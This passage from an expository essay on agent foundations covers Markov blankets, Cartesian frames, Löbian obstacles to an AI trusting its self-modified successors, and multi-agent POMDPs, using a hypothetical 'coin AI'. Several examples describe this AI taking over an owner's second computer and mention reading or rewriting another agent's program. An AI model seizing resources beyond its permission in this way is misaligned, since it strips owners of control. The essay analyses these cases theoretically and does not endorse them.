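Another approach looks for the surface that separates an agent from everything else. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables $b$ such that, once we know $b$, the variables inside ($z$) and outside ($s$) tell us nothing more about each other:

$$p(s,z\mid b)=p(s\mid b)\,p(z\mid b).$$

For the coin AI, $b$ might consist of the signals through its camera, its motor cables and its network port. The AI's memory is correlated with the coin's position, but only because of signals that crossed this boundary. We have to know the whole history of the signals, because the AI may remember something that the camera recorded an hour ago and that has since disappeared from both the camera and the room.

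The neuroscientist Karl Friston made Markov blankets central to the free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how things keep themselves distinct from their surroundings. But many things with a blanket aren't agents. *Understanding Agency Through Markov Blankets* gives the example of a rock, which has reasonably clear boundaries. Blankets are also far too common to identify agents. In a causal graph, every variable has a blanket, made up of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects, so even a speck of air at a single moment has one.

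Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, presented an objection he credited to the researcher Sam Eisenstat. Suppose a causal graph of the coin AI's room has one variable for each small region of space at each moment. The robot is in the middle of the room at noon, and a minute later it will be on the left or the right, depending on where it sees the coin. A blanket is a fixed set of variables, so we have to choose it before we know where the robot goes. If we put both sides of the room inside the blanket, it contains a region of empty air, and if we choose only one side, the robot may be on the other. We could avoid this by giving the graph a variable for "the state of the robot, wherever it is", but we would have to identify the robot to define that variable, so we wouldn't need the blanket to find it.

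A commenter replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. A blanket can be any quantity that we can calculate from the state of the world, not just a set of variables in the original graph. For example, it can be the temperature and lighting at the robot's surface, wherever that surface is. Demski accepted this and marked his post "no longer endorsed". The commenter still saw a gap in the approach, because we seem to need to know where the agent is to know which quantity is the blanket. Demski disagreed, arguing that we can know that the conditions at the surface form a blanket without knowing where the surface is. But someone still has to define "the robot's surface" for every state of the world, which involves much of the work of recognising a robot.

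The broader definition also doesn't automatically distinguish an agent's inputs from its outputs. When a blanket is part of a causal graph, the arrows show which influences go in and which come out, but Demski pointed out that a quantity calculated from the state of the world doesn't automatically come with such arrows. In the same discussion, another commenter suggested that Andrew Critch, who also works on agents' boundaries, had solved the problem by letting the boundary depend on the state of the world. Demski doubted that this was a Markov blanket, because Critch's boundary only has to block information approximately. He also asked how to define conditional independence for a boundary that moves with the state.

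### Finding a boundary that moves

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm that searches for moving boundaries in data. It labels each small element of a system as inside an object, on its boundary or in the environment, and the labels can change over time. An element must be part of the boundary before it can move from the environment to the inside. Since a system has an enormous number of possible boundaries (Markov blankets), the algorithm favours those that give the simplest description of the whole system's behaviour.

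Beck and Ramstead tested the algorithm on a simulated fuse, among other systems. It usually labelled the flame as an object moving along the fuse, even though the flame is made of different material at every moment. They also tried it on Newton's cradle, a row of hanging balls in which a ball that swings in at one end knocks another out at the far end. The algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment. In its second most common solution, the still balls were the boundary, with the object on one side and the environment on the other. Beck and Ramstead say that people also see the cradle in both ways. They claim only that good labels help with prediction, not that the labels have any metaphysical significance.

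The algorithm finds boundaries without anyone drawing them first, although someone has to choose what to measure. It doesn't determine which of the objects are agents, since a flame meets the definition just as a robot would. The definition alone also can't settle whether the second computer becomes part of the coin AI, because each computer has a blanket, and so do the two together, both before and after the takeover. The algorithm could add the second computer to the AI after the takeover if that made the overall description simpler. But if the computer still spends most of its time on the owner's bookkeeping, the simplest description of its activity may keep it as a separate object, even though the AI now decides when the shutter opens.

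Before he withdrew his objection to Markov blankets, Demski said in a conversation recorded in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* that he wanted a mathematical definition of trying not to violate another agent's boundary. He saw no fundamental reason why one couldn't exist, but he also saw no existing framework that would provide it instead. The frameworks he mentioned included Cartesian frames.

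### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames in a series of posts in 2020, and Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, present the main ideas to philosophers. A Cartesian frame has a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of possible states of the environment, and a map that takes each pair to a possible world:

$$\cdot : A\times E\to W.$$

We can write a small frame as a table. Here the agent is the first computer, which controls the levers, and the second computer's shutter is part of the environment.

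| | Shutter open | Shutter shut |
|---|---|---|
| Pull | $w_1$: coin in the slot | $w_2$: coin on the shutter |
| Wait | $w_3$: coin on the table, slot open | $w_4$: coin on the table, slot covered |

The same four worlds fit other frames. If we swap the rows and columns, the second computer is the agent and the levers belong to its environment. If the agent is both computers together, it has four options, such as "pull and open", and the environment has a single state. We could also give the agent one option and let the environment alone determine which world occurs. Each frame is dualistic, in that it separates an agent from an environment, but the theory doesn't treat any one division as the true one.

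The definition of a Cartesian frame doesn't require an agent to have a goal or to adapt. In one of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, a driver chooses a road while the weather varies. If we swap the frame's rows and columns, the weather becomes the agent, "choosing" between rain, cloud and sunshine. Someone must therefore choose an agent and a set of possible worlds first. Cartesian frames describe how one such choice relates to another, but they don't identify which things are agents.

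The choice of worlds can make an agent disappear. Suppose we record only whether the coin has left the table. Then $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the same world, and so are $w_3$ and $w_4$. The two columns of the table become identical, and the theory treats duplicate columns as one, so the table no longer represents the shutter. In the frame where the second computer is the agent, its two options merge into one, so it has no choice to make.

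### A formal definition of a subagent

In research on impact measures, a subagent was something that an agent builds. Garrabrant and colleagues use the word for a relation between frames. One agent is a subagent of another if its choice is part of what determines the other's choice. Let $b$ be an option of the smaller agent, $f$ the state of everything else that helps to determine what the larger agent does, and $e$ the state of the larger agent's environment. The smaller agent and $f$ together select one of the larger agent's options, $b\star f$, and the resulting world is

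$$(b\star f)\cdot e.$$

The smaller agent's environment therefore consists of both $f$ and $e$, just as a team player's environment includes both teammates and opponents. If the coin AI runs on both computers, the first computer is a subagent of it. Here $b$ is "pull" or "wait", $f$ is "open" or "shut", and each pair of $b$ and $f$ is one of the AI's four options.

The definition also covers an agent that gives up some of its options. If the AI commits itself to keeping the shutter open, it has two options left instead of four, and the committed AI is a subagent of the earlier one. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that we can always get from an agent to any of its subagents by first removing some options and then moving some of the remaining choices into the environment.

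The opposite operation, which they call internalizing, moves a choice from the environment into the agent. It describes the takeover exactly, because the shutter stops being a column of the table and becomes part of the AI's options. But the four-option frame was already available before the takeover, when it described two unrelated computers that we had chosen to consider together. The theory doesn't determine when the larger frame begins to describe one agent. We need evidence of the kind Kenton and colleagues look for to determine that, such as whether the shutter command changes when someone reverses the wiring.

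We can also represent the takeover without changing the agent at all. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* says that the elements of $A$ aren't outputs but "possible ways the agent can choose to be". An option can therefore include plans that reach outside the machine, and we can add a third row to the first computer's table:

| | Owner leaves the shutter open | Owner leaves it shut |
|---|---|---|
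| Pull | $w_1$ | $w_2$ |
| Wait | $w_3$ | $w_4$ |
| Take over the second computer, open the shutter and pull | $w_1$ | $w_1$ |

In this frame, the AI gains a computer, but the boundary between agent and environment doesn't move. Whether the takeover is a good idea depends on what the worlds contain, and these four leave out the owner, who has lost control of the computer. If we add that loss to their descriptions, the AI can weigh it when comparing the rows.

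## Can an AI trust its successors without a special rule?

An AI that has no special category for itself must predict its own later choices the same way it predicts anything else. If the coin AI considers leaving the levers until tomorrow, it must treat the program that will run tomorrow like any other machine in the room, and it needs some reason to expect that program to get the coin into the slot.

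Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, wrote an equation for agents in this position. They reached it in two steps. In the first, the agent only proposes its next policy, and the environment determines which policy it actually gets. For example, a technician might edit the program overnight. In the second step, the environment also does the agent's computing, since the processor is part of the environment. All that remains of the agent is a series of states $\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots$, each containing its program and memory at one moment. The value of such a series is

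$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability that the environment produces the state $\pi_t$ after the earlier ones, $u$ is the utility of the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of moment $t$.

AIXI's formula maximises again at every future step, whatever has happened to the hardware, but this equation maximises only once, over the first state, $\pi_1$, which has a maximum length in bits. Orseau and Ring say that this is exactly the task of people who try to build a general AI, because they choose a first program and what happens after that depends on the world.

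One of Orseau and Ring's examples is set in a grid like the Game of Life. The agent is a small square of cells with a certain pattern, its "heart", in the middle. Utility is 1 at each moment when the heart is intact and 0 otherwise, and moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart. The best initial state is the one whose heart survives longest on average. Such an agent may have to learn about its surroundings and dodge incoming patterns, but no part of it needs to represent the utility function. The agent may also drift away from its original cells or merge with its surroundings. In that case, Orseau and Ring treat $\pi_t$ as a window onto whatever part of the world the utility function depends on.

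The equation ranks initial programs. It doesn't give a program a way to judge a change to itself, and the next step was to look for one.

### An AI that checks a proof before it acts

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, reduce the problem to a single decision. The AI makes an observation $o$ and chooses an action $a$, which determines both its outward behavior, such as sending a command to its arm, and its next internal state. The AI keeps the same program by choosing an internal state that matches its present one. Because every action has an internal part, the designer doesn't have to define which actions are internal. The AI has a definition of the function $EU(o,a)$, which gives the expected utility of each action, but may be unable to calculate its values.

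The AI has two parts. The *suggester* is a clever program that the designer doesn't fully trust. It proposes an action $a$ together with a proof, in a theory $T$, that

$$EU(o,a)\ge EU(o,f(o)),$$

where $f(o)$ is a fallback action such as doing nothing. The *verifier* checks the proof line by line. If the proof is valid, the AI takes the proposed action, and otherwise it takes the fallback. However badly the suggester behaves, the AI does at least as well as the fallback, provided that everything $T$ proves is true.

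Now suppose the suggester proposes an action that will leave the AI with a new suggester and a new fallback $f'$, and with a verifier that accepts proofs in a theory $T'$. To get this past the present verifier, the suggester can try to prove three things:

1. The value of the rewrite is the average value of what the new version will do, over everything it might observe next. (The model also allows for a chance that something breaks the link between the AI's program and its behaviour.)
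2. If the new version always used its own fallback, the result would be at least as good as the old fallback.
3. Whatever the new version observes, the action it actually takes is at least as good as its fallback.

The first two are claims about the world, and the suggester may be able to prove them when the world is simple enough. The third looks as though it should be the easiest. The new version's code shows that it takes its fallback unless it has a proof in $T'$ that another action is at least as good. But to use this fact, the present AI must get from "there is a proof in $T'$" to "it is true". It needs

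$$T\vdash\forall n\,\big(\Box_{T'}\,\varphi(n)\to\varphi(n)\big),$$

where $\Box_{T'}$ means "provable in $T'$". If $T'$ is the same theory as $T$, this is the step that Löb's theorem blocks. A theory with this axiom about itself would prove that *every* action is at least as good as the new fallback, including smashing the slot. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the designer, who believes that $T$ proves only truths, used the same argument to approve the original design.

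Fallenstein and Soares also fit Schmidhuber's Gödel machine into this scheme, as an AI whose fallback is to go on being the same machine. This fallback causes a second difficulty, because the machine's rule requires a proof that a rewrite is strictly better than staying the same, and the machine can't prove this for any rewrite. If its theory contained a contradiction, its verifier would accept any proposal, and might happen to accept the best one possible. The machine can't rule this out because it can't prove that its theory is free of contradictions.

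### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares use an example about a button to explain why the designer shouldn't simply add the missing axiom and hope that the AI never uses it to approve anything absurd. The AI's only goal is that the button is pressed, no matter when. Each day it can press the button, or it can do nothing and face the same choice the next day.

When the AI considers waiting, it knows that tomorrow's version will either press the button or wait, and will wait only if it has proved that the button will still be pressed later. If the AI trusts that proof, it concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. Tomorrow's version has the same program and the same reasons, so it waits too, as does every later version. The button is never pressed, even though each version has a proof that it will be.

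All three steps of the suggester's proof hold in this case if pressing is the fallback, with a value of 1. First, the value of waiting today is the value of whatever tomorrow's version does. Second, if tomorrow's version used its fallback, the value would be 1, which is as good as pressing today. The third step follows from the axiom of trust. Together, the steps prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing.

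An AI that uses ordinary set theory without the axiom can't complete the third step, so it defaults to pressing the button, as its designer wanted. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents this mistake, and a designer who removes the obstacle has to check that the mistake doesn't come back.

A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* traced the error to a chain of reasoning that has no base case. Each version relies on the next, so no version has to press the button itself. If the button stops working after ten days, the tenth day's version can't rely on a successor, so it presses. The ninth day's version can then safely leave the job to the tenth. The commenter concluded that the button will be pressed in any finite universe, or whenever the first agent arranges its successors in an order that must end. This resolves the puzzle about the button, but the designer of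 an AI meant to run indefinitely would have to choose a deadline, and the AI would have no reason to act before it.

An AI that maximises expected utility has a simpler reason to press the button now, as long as it isn't completely sure that its successor will press it. If it thinks there is a 1 percent chance that tomorrow's version will fail to press, waiting is worth at most 0.99 and pressing is worth 1, so it presses. But Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Christiano and colleagues, which used probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, had the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

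### Chains of theories

One approach gives the parent and its successor different theories. In the finite stack described earlier, each theory trusts only the one below it, so the AI eventually runs out of levels. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an AI that keeps the same program also counts as having a successor, so even waiting until tomorrow uses up a level if the AI needs to trust what it will prove then.

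Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper describes a stack with no bottom. Each theory $T_n$ proves that everything $T_{n+1}$ proves is true, and the numbers go up forever. The definition looks circular, because the axioms of each theory refer to the next, but Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, reports a proof that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind. It is harder to keep the theories consistent. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, present a version of the trick that they credit to Albert Visser, which works by adding an escape clause:

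$$T_n=\begin{cases}\text{arithmetic}+\text{"}T_{n+1}\text{ is trustworthy"} & \text{if none of the numbers } 0,\dots,n \text{ encodes a}\\ & \text{proof of a contradiction in set theory}\\ \text{arithmetic alone} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If set theory is consistent, the escape clause never applies, and every theory trusts the next. If set theory contained a contradiction, the chain would stop at some number, leaving finitely many theories, which set theory can prove consistent. Hence set theory proves that either set theory or $T_0$ is consistent. If $T_0$ were inconsistent, set theory could prove that and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out for a consistent theory. So $T_0$ is consistent if set theory is.

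These theories give the AI a false belief. None of them can consistently hold that the chain of trust goes on forever, so each proves that the chain stops somewhere, and therefore that set theory contains a contradiction. This belief would affect what the AI does. Suppose someone sets up a machine beside the slot. The machine checks possible proofs one by one and drops the coin in when it finds a contradiction in set theory. The AI can prove that the machine will eventually drop the coin in, so it may leave the levers alone and wait forever.

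Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, removed the false belief by asking for less trust. In this chain, built with Paul Christiano, each theory says only that the next is free of contradictions, with the same escape clause:

$$T_n=\text{arithmetic}+\big(\psi(n)\to\mathrm{Con}(T_{n+1})\big).$$

Here $\psi(n)$ is the statement that $n$ doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory, and $\mathrm{Con}$ means "is consistent". This is enough for some goals. Suppose the goal is that the slot never breaks, in a world that a computer could simulate. If the slot broke on some day, the successor's theory could prove it by simulating the world up to that day. If the same theory also proved that the slot never breaks, it would contradict itself. The parent knows that the theory is consistent, so it can rely on a proof that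 the slot never breaks. The argument works for any goal that a finite calculation would refute if it failed. "The coin reaches the slot one day" is not such a goal, because no finite number of days without the coin refutes it.

Fallenstein and Soares extend this method to goals with discounted rewards. Suppose pressing the button earns 1 today, 0.9 tomorrow, 0.81 the day after, and so on. If a claim that waiting is worth at least 0.81 is false, a finite calculation can now detect this, because if nobody has pressed the button after those three days, the most that anyone can still earn is 0.729. The AI can therefore trust its successor's proof of such a claim, and the chain of trust can continue indefinitely. The drawback is that the AI's designer must value results less the later they come.

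How far such chains can be extended depends on the logical form of the goal. According to Łełyk and Walsh, a computer could list an endless chain of theories that are each right about all statements like "the coin reaches the slot one day" and each prove that the next theory is too. Agents using these theories could not put off pressing the button forever, because the first agent would then have proved something false about it. The limit comes one level higher, with statements like "from some day on, the coin stays in the slot". Walsh and Fedor Pakhomov had proved that no computer can list an endless chain of theories that are each right about all statements of this form and each prove that the next is too. Łełyk and Walsh found such chains among lists that no computer can generate, but only under some ways of describing the lists, and an AI that builds its successors by computation can't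 use them. A cleverer construction therefore won't give such an AI full trust of this form.

### One theory for every generation

The chains give each generation a different theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also contains a proposal by Fallenstein, called *parametric polymorphism*, that keeps the same one. Programmers call a function polymorphic if it works on inputs of any type. The AI's theory contains a symbol $\kappa$ for a natural number whose value it doesn't know, so its proofs have to work for every value. For each statement $\varphi$, it has the axiom

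$$\kappa>0\to\big(\Box\,\varphi(\kappa)\to\varphi(\kappa-1)\big).$$

In words, if the successor has proved something about $\kappa$, the parent may believe it about $\kappa-1$.

For example, suppose the AI takes an action only if it can prove that nobody will be hurt for $\kappa$ days, and a successor that starts tomorrow uses the same rule. The AI can conclude that the successor's actions are safe for $\kappa-1$ days from tomorrow. If today is also safe, that makes $\kappa$ days. The axiom is safe to add because it is true for every value of $\kappa$. It has no effect at 0, and at any other number it is true if the theorems are true at the number before. A designer can therefore conclude that the AI and its successors are safe for any number of days, although the AI can't prove this general statement.

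The AI can't use this method for a goal that takes time. It can't prove that the coin will be in the slot within $\kappa$ days, because $\kappa$ might be 0. This possibility also prevents procrastination, since an AI that has to ensure that the button is pressed within $\kappa$ days must press it at once.

Weaver kept a single theory by adding the word *assertible* to it. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. His axioms let the AI infer "$A$ is assertible" from $A$, but not $A$ from "$A$ is assertible". The theory can then prove that everything it proves is assertible. Löb's theorem doesn't apply here, because it concerns the step from "provable" to "true". Weaver also added a rule that if $A$ permits an action, "$A$ is assertible" permits it too.

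The rule works where the earlier repair failed, when the AI knows that either $A$ is true or $A$ is provable. Each possibility implies that $A$ is assertible, so the AI may act. Weaver also proves that if the original axioms are true, the theory never proves a false statement of arithmetic to be assertible, so his rule is much safer than the self-referring criterion that approved every action. However, he has to give up some ordinary logic, because the AI can't assume that each statement about assertibility is either true or false.

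Trusting a successor to act takes more. Weaver lets agent number $i$ act if it can prove that its action makes the goal assertible $\kappa_i$ times over, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that the coin reaches the slot". Relying on a successor adds one layer, so he requires

$$\kappa_i=\kappa_{i+1}+1.$$

The successor has a proof with $\kappa_2$ layers, so the parent gets one with $\kappa_2+1$, which is exactly the $\kappa_1$ layers it needs. All the agents reason in the same theory. The numbers must fall by one forever, which ordinary natural numbers cannot do. But any finite part of the sequence is possible, so the theory is consistent. Weaver suggests thinking of $\kappa_1$ as an unspecified, very large number. He doubts that the problem has a standard solution as posed.

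The argument also has a gap that resembles procrastination. The parent has to know that its successor will take some permitted action, but activating a third agent is a permitted action. Under these conditions, each agent could activate the next while the coin stays on the table. Weaver's simpler suggestion is to restrict which source code a machine may rewrite. This avoids the strange numbers, but the designer again has to divide the machine into parts with different rules.

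### Do proofs matter for real systems?

All these repairs are for an AI that acts only on proofs. When Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft appeared, some readers doubted that the problem would ever arise in practice. One asked why this model was more relevant than a dozen others, such as modelling a self-improving AI on the Chinese economy. Another pointed out that people evolved and seem to manage without a solution. Defenders answered that the draft was meant to start on a vague question by finding one precise difficulty, not to predict that the difficulty would block AI. They added that evolution never had to produce minds that keep a goal extremely reliably through a very large number of rewrites.

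As an example of what a lack of trust might lead to, one defender described an agent that would accept ten dollars to let someone kill it, because it can't see any value in its own future decisions. The defender conceded that real agents probably won't use logic this naively. On this view, probabilities weaken the proofs that trust is impossible but don't prove that it is possible.

Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but give two reasons for studying it anyway. First, logic is well suited to reasoning about source code, and an AI may use it whenever it wants very high confidence in some property of its next version. Second, they expect similar problems in systems that don't use proofs.

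The first reason only partly supports the model. An AI can prove that a new program never writes outside its own memory without trusting any proof the new program will find later. The obstacle arises when the successor will itself decide what to do by proving things. The second reason has better support, because the informal argument for leaving the button until tomorrow doesn't involve proofs. It requires only an agent that trusts its later self enough. The system by Christiano and colleagues is an actual example, but one example doesn't show that the AI systems people build will have the problem. To find out whether probabilities help, researchers need to prove results about agents that use them.

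### Agents that maximise expected utility

Demski and colleagues set out to do this in 2025 with theorems about agents that rank actions by expected utility. The mathematics treats self-modifying actions as a special category, but the agent's decision rule doesn't use that category. The agent compares all its actions on the same scale, and the question is whether a self-modifying action ever ranks strictly above the others.

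For an ordinary expected-utility agent, it can. Suppose someone who can predict the agent perfectly flips a fair coin. On heads, they ask the agent for \$10. On tails, they pay it \$100 if it would have handed over the \$10 on heads. Before the flip, being the kind of agent that pays is worth

$$\tfrac12(100)-\tfrac12(10)=45$$

dollars. Once the agent has seen heads, paying is a pure loss, so it refuses. An agent that foresees this would like to rewrite itself beforehand into one that pays. Demski and colleagues therefore use *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent picks the action it would have wanted to commit to before seeing anything. This agent pays and has no need for the rewrite.

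The version in their main theorem chooses its response to each observation separately, so it can fail in another way. Suppose the agent will choose a red or a green button twice, with its memory wiped in between. It gets \$10 for choosing green both times, \$5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be green with probability 0.2, green is worth \$2 and red is worth \$4, so it chooses red. It would do better to rewire itself to choose green both times. The theorem has to assume that the agent never faces such problems.

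The proof works by comparing a self-modification with a pretence. Suppose the coin AI could solder its own circuits today so that tomorrow it is bound to pull the second lever. It could also go through the same motions with a cold soldering iron. Let "best" mean the best action that isn't a self-modification when it refers to today. The proof is then a chain:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{value of soldering today}\\
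&=\text{value of pretending today and pulling lever 2 tomorrow}\\
&\le\text{value of the best pair of actions for today and tomorrow}\\
&\le\text{value of the best action today, with tomorrow's action set by a joint calculation}\\
&=\text{value of the best action today, with tomorrow's action set by the usual rule}\\
&=\text{value of the best action today.}
\end{aligned}$$

Each step except the first inequality needs an assumption. The first equality assumes that the world is fair, meaning that the outcome depends only on what the AI does and not on how it came to do it. If someone paid the AI for having a soldered circuit, the equality would fail. The next step assumes that the AI expects its joint calculation to find something as good as the best pair. The step after that assumes that the two days raise no problem like the one with the red and green buttons, and the last assumes that the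 AI knows its own decision rule. Under these assumptions, soldering is never strictly better than the best ordinary action. The AI doesn't have to know which lever it will pull tomorrow, so the result respects the Vingean principle, at least formally.

Demski and colleagues acknowledge the theorem's weak points. A self-modification in this theorem changes the response to exactly one observation and can't force a further self-modification, whereas a new planner would change nearly everything. The assumption about the joint calculation is also stronger than it looks, because the AI must know how good its future action will be, or overestimate it, even though it needn't know what the action is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The AI must also have expectations about its own expectations,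 and there is no practical way to calculate these yet.

The theorem also covers a narrower case than the coin AI's decision about whether to buy a processor. It gives conditions under which an agent is content to stay as it is. Under those conditions, the agent already finds the best action by its own rule, so better planning wouldn't help it. A real AI would rewrite itself because it can't calculate everything, and it would have to decide whether to trust a successor that calculates more. Demski and colleagues plan to build on a theory of agents that are uncertain about the results of their own calculations, but they have only conjectures about what a trust theorem for such agents would be.

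*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* takes a step in that direction. It replaces the exact steps in the chain with approximate ones and shows that the errors simply add up:

$$\text{value of self-modifying}\le\text{value of the best ordinary action}+\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\varepsilon_3.$$

The three errors come from the joint calculation, coordination between the two choices, and the AI's knowledge of its own rule. The AI makes its choices over many rounds and compares the rewards predicted in different proposals with those it gets. If its learning meets certain conditions, the average error per round shrinks to zero. The AI no longer has to know in advance how good its future choices will be.

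An AI's average error rate can keep falling even if it never stops making serious errors. If it makes one in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it makes 100 in the first 10,000 rounds, an average of 0.01, and the average continues to fall after that. This may be acceptable for pulling levers, but an AI that has to survive a billion rewrites faces the same accumulation of risk that led Yudkowsky and Herreshoff to use proofs.

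The new result also keeps the limit of one changed response per self-modification, and it requires either a condition on how the AI's choices depend on one another or an AI that explores, meaning it tries actions to learn their value. The coin AI can explore its levers because it can pull a bad one and then stop. Demski and colleagues expect even more realistic theorems to limit self-modification, because an agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is when the consequences never end.

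## Does an AI need the concept of an agent to predict others?

In 1997, the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 (University at Buffalo, *Chess and Informatics*). Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves; otherwise they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. But they could foresee that it would try to win, because they had built it to search for winning moves.

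The coin AI may be in the programmers' position if it meets a machine that plans better than it does. It can't work out the machine's next step, and the machine's goal may be the most useful thing it knows. That is a strong reason to give an AI the concept of an agent, at least for making predictions.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a weak chess player who believes Kasparov is better than some other grandmaster. In any position, the weak player would guess the same next move for both, namely the best move the weak player can find. The belief changes only how likely they think Kasparov is to win. Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but is confident they will reach the airport.

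### How a goal predicts an outcome

Suppose a robot stands on a grid, with the coin ten squares east and ten squares north of it. The robot will take one of the shortest routes, and the coin AI considers them all equally likely. There are 184,756 such routes, and at each of the twenty steps the odds of east against north are even. If the AI knew only those odds and treated the steps as independent, it would give the robot this chance of ending up at the coin:

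$$\frac{184{,}756}{2^{20}}\approx0.18.$$

If the AI knows that the robot is heading for the coin, the chance is 1. The steps depend on one another, since a robot that has already gone east ten times must then go north every time to reach the coin. The short statement "It wants the coin" captures all of this dependence.

If the odds for each move in a chess game take the whole position into account, they determine the odds of the result. A commenter under the essay thought instead that the odds of each of Kasparov's moves don't tell us who will win, unlike the odds of every bounce in a pinball machine, which let us prove that the ball will reach the bottom. A table with the odds of the robot's next step from every square would likewise predict the robot as well as its goal does. But the goal is a much shorter description, and it still works after someone puts up a wall, when the table would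 need rewriting.

Other commenters pointed out that we can often predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it, even when no agent is involved. A thermostat set to 20 degrees will keep a room at about that temperature, although we can't say when the heating will come on without knowing the weather and how many people will be there. Astronomers can calculate where a planet will be next year without calculating where it will be next month. One commenter replied that gravity never takes water up a small rise to reach a longer descent beyond it. A driver will find a way around a barrier that would stop a pinball.

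Goals are especially good for the kind of prediction described in the reply, but the examples count against a sharp category of agents. An AI that used goals to predict only things it had already classified as agents could not use that shortcut for the thermostat. It would do better to try goals as one possible explanation for the behavior of anything it meets.

### Reasoning about what others believe

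A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a standard model of an agent that can't see the whole state of the world. The agent gives each possible state a probability, updates the probabilities after every action and observation, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Any other agents appear in the model only as random disturbances.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extend this to *interactive* POMDPs, in which each possible state consists of a physical state and a model of the other agent. An *intentional* model attributes beliefs, preferences and rational choice to that agent, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance. A *subintentional* model attributes none of these and may assume, for example, that the other agent picks each action with some fixed but unknown frequency. An agent can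 assign some probability to both kinds of model and update those probabilities as it gets evidence.

Their example is a game with two doors. A tiger is behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door costs 100, and listening costs 1. A player who listens hears a growl from the correct side 85 percent of the time. A player thinking only about the current turn should therefore open a door if the tiger is behind the other one with a probability $p$ for which

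$$10p-100(1-p)>-1,$$

which means $p>0.9$. One growl isn't enough, but two from the same side are.

A second player makes the growls less reliable, because the tiger moves to a random door whenever anyone opens one. Doors also creak. When the other player opens a door, a player hears a creak from that door 90 percent of the time, and when the other player listens, a player hears silence 90 percent of the time. The table applies these numbers to a player who has heard two growls from the left. Except in the first row, this player thinks the other player has a 10 percent chance of opening each door on any turn.

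| Situation | Chance that the tiger is on the left | Expected points for opening the right door |
|---|---|---|
| No other player | 97.0% | 6.7 |
| Another player, and creaks are inaudible | 95.3% | 4.8 |
| Silence with the second growl | 96.9% | 6.6 |
| A creak from the left door with the second growl | 89.6% | −1.4 |

In the last case, the player should listen again.

A player can do better still by asking why the other would open a door. Suppose the other player treats everyone else as random noise, considers one turn at a time, and opens a door only when at least 90 percent sure. Such a player has level-0 beliefs, which concern only the physical world. A level-1 player can reason about them: "You have heard at most one growl, so you aren't sure enough to open a door yet." It can therefore count its own first two growls in full. By the third turn, the other player has heard two growls,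 which came from the same side with probability

$$0.85^2+0.15^2=0.745.$$

The level-1 player now gives a door about a 75 percent chance of opening, rather than the random model's constant 20 percent. It also knows that its old evidence will probably be worthless after this turn.

A level-2 player has beliefs about level-1 players, and so on. Computers can only approximate the solution when the levels never end. With a finite number of levels, the work grows quickly as levels are added. If a player considers ten models at each level, three levels require solving about a thousand ordinary POMDPs.

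### An opponent outside the model

Suppose that every night the coin AI sends a coin through either the left or the right hatch, and a guard blocks one of them. The AI thinks the guard has a fixed habit, such as blocking the left hatch 70 percent of the time, so it chooses the right hatch and expects to succeed 70 percent of the time. But the guard reasons one level higher, expects the AI to assume this habit and go right, and blocks the right hatch.

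The AI can try to learn from this by counting how often the guard has blocked each hatch. It starts with a count of one for each side, chooses the side with the lower count, and goes right if the counts are equal. The guard knows this rule and can use it to work out which hatch the AI will choose. On the first night the AI goes right, and the guard blocks the right. The count for the right is now higher, so the next night the AI goes left, and the guard blocks the left. The counts are equal again, and the pattern repeats forever.

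The AI never gets a coin through, yet every night it estimates its chance of success at 50 percent or more. It considers only fixed frequencies, and the best fixed frequency for alternating blocks is one half, so it misses the alternation that anyone watching would notice. The designer could add the hypothesis that the guard alternates, but a guard who knew about it could exploit the new rule in the same way. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge that agents with a finite number of levels may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent.

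Interactive POMDPs also have special rules for other agents. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that an agent can't directly change or observe another agent's model, and can influence that agent's beliefs only through what that agent observes. They make these assumptions to respect agents' autonomy and exclude "mind control". But a physical AI could open the guard's case and read or rewrite the guard's program, and this framework has no direct way to represent those actions. The designer also has to include each agent in the state from the start, so the state has no place for a robot that the AI builds partway through.

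### The grain of truth

We could instead let the AI consider every program that might be producing what it observes, without dividing programs into agents and other things. Suppose the AI gives each hypothesis $\nu$ a weight $w_\nu$ and predicts with the weighted average, $\xi$. If the true hypothesis is $\mu$, then for any history $x$,

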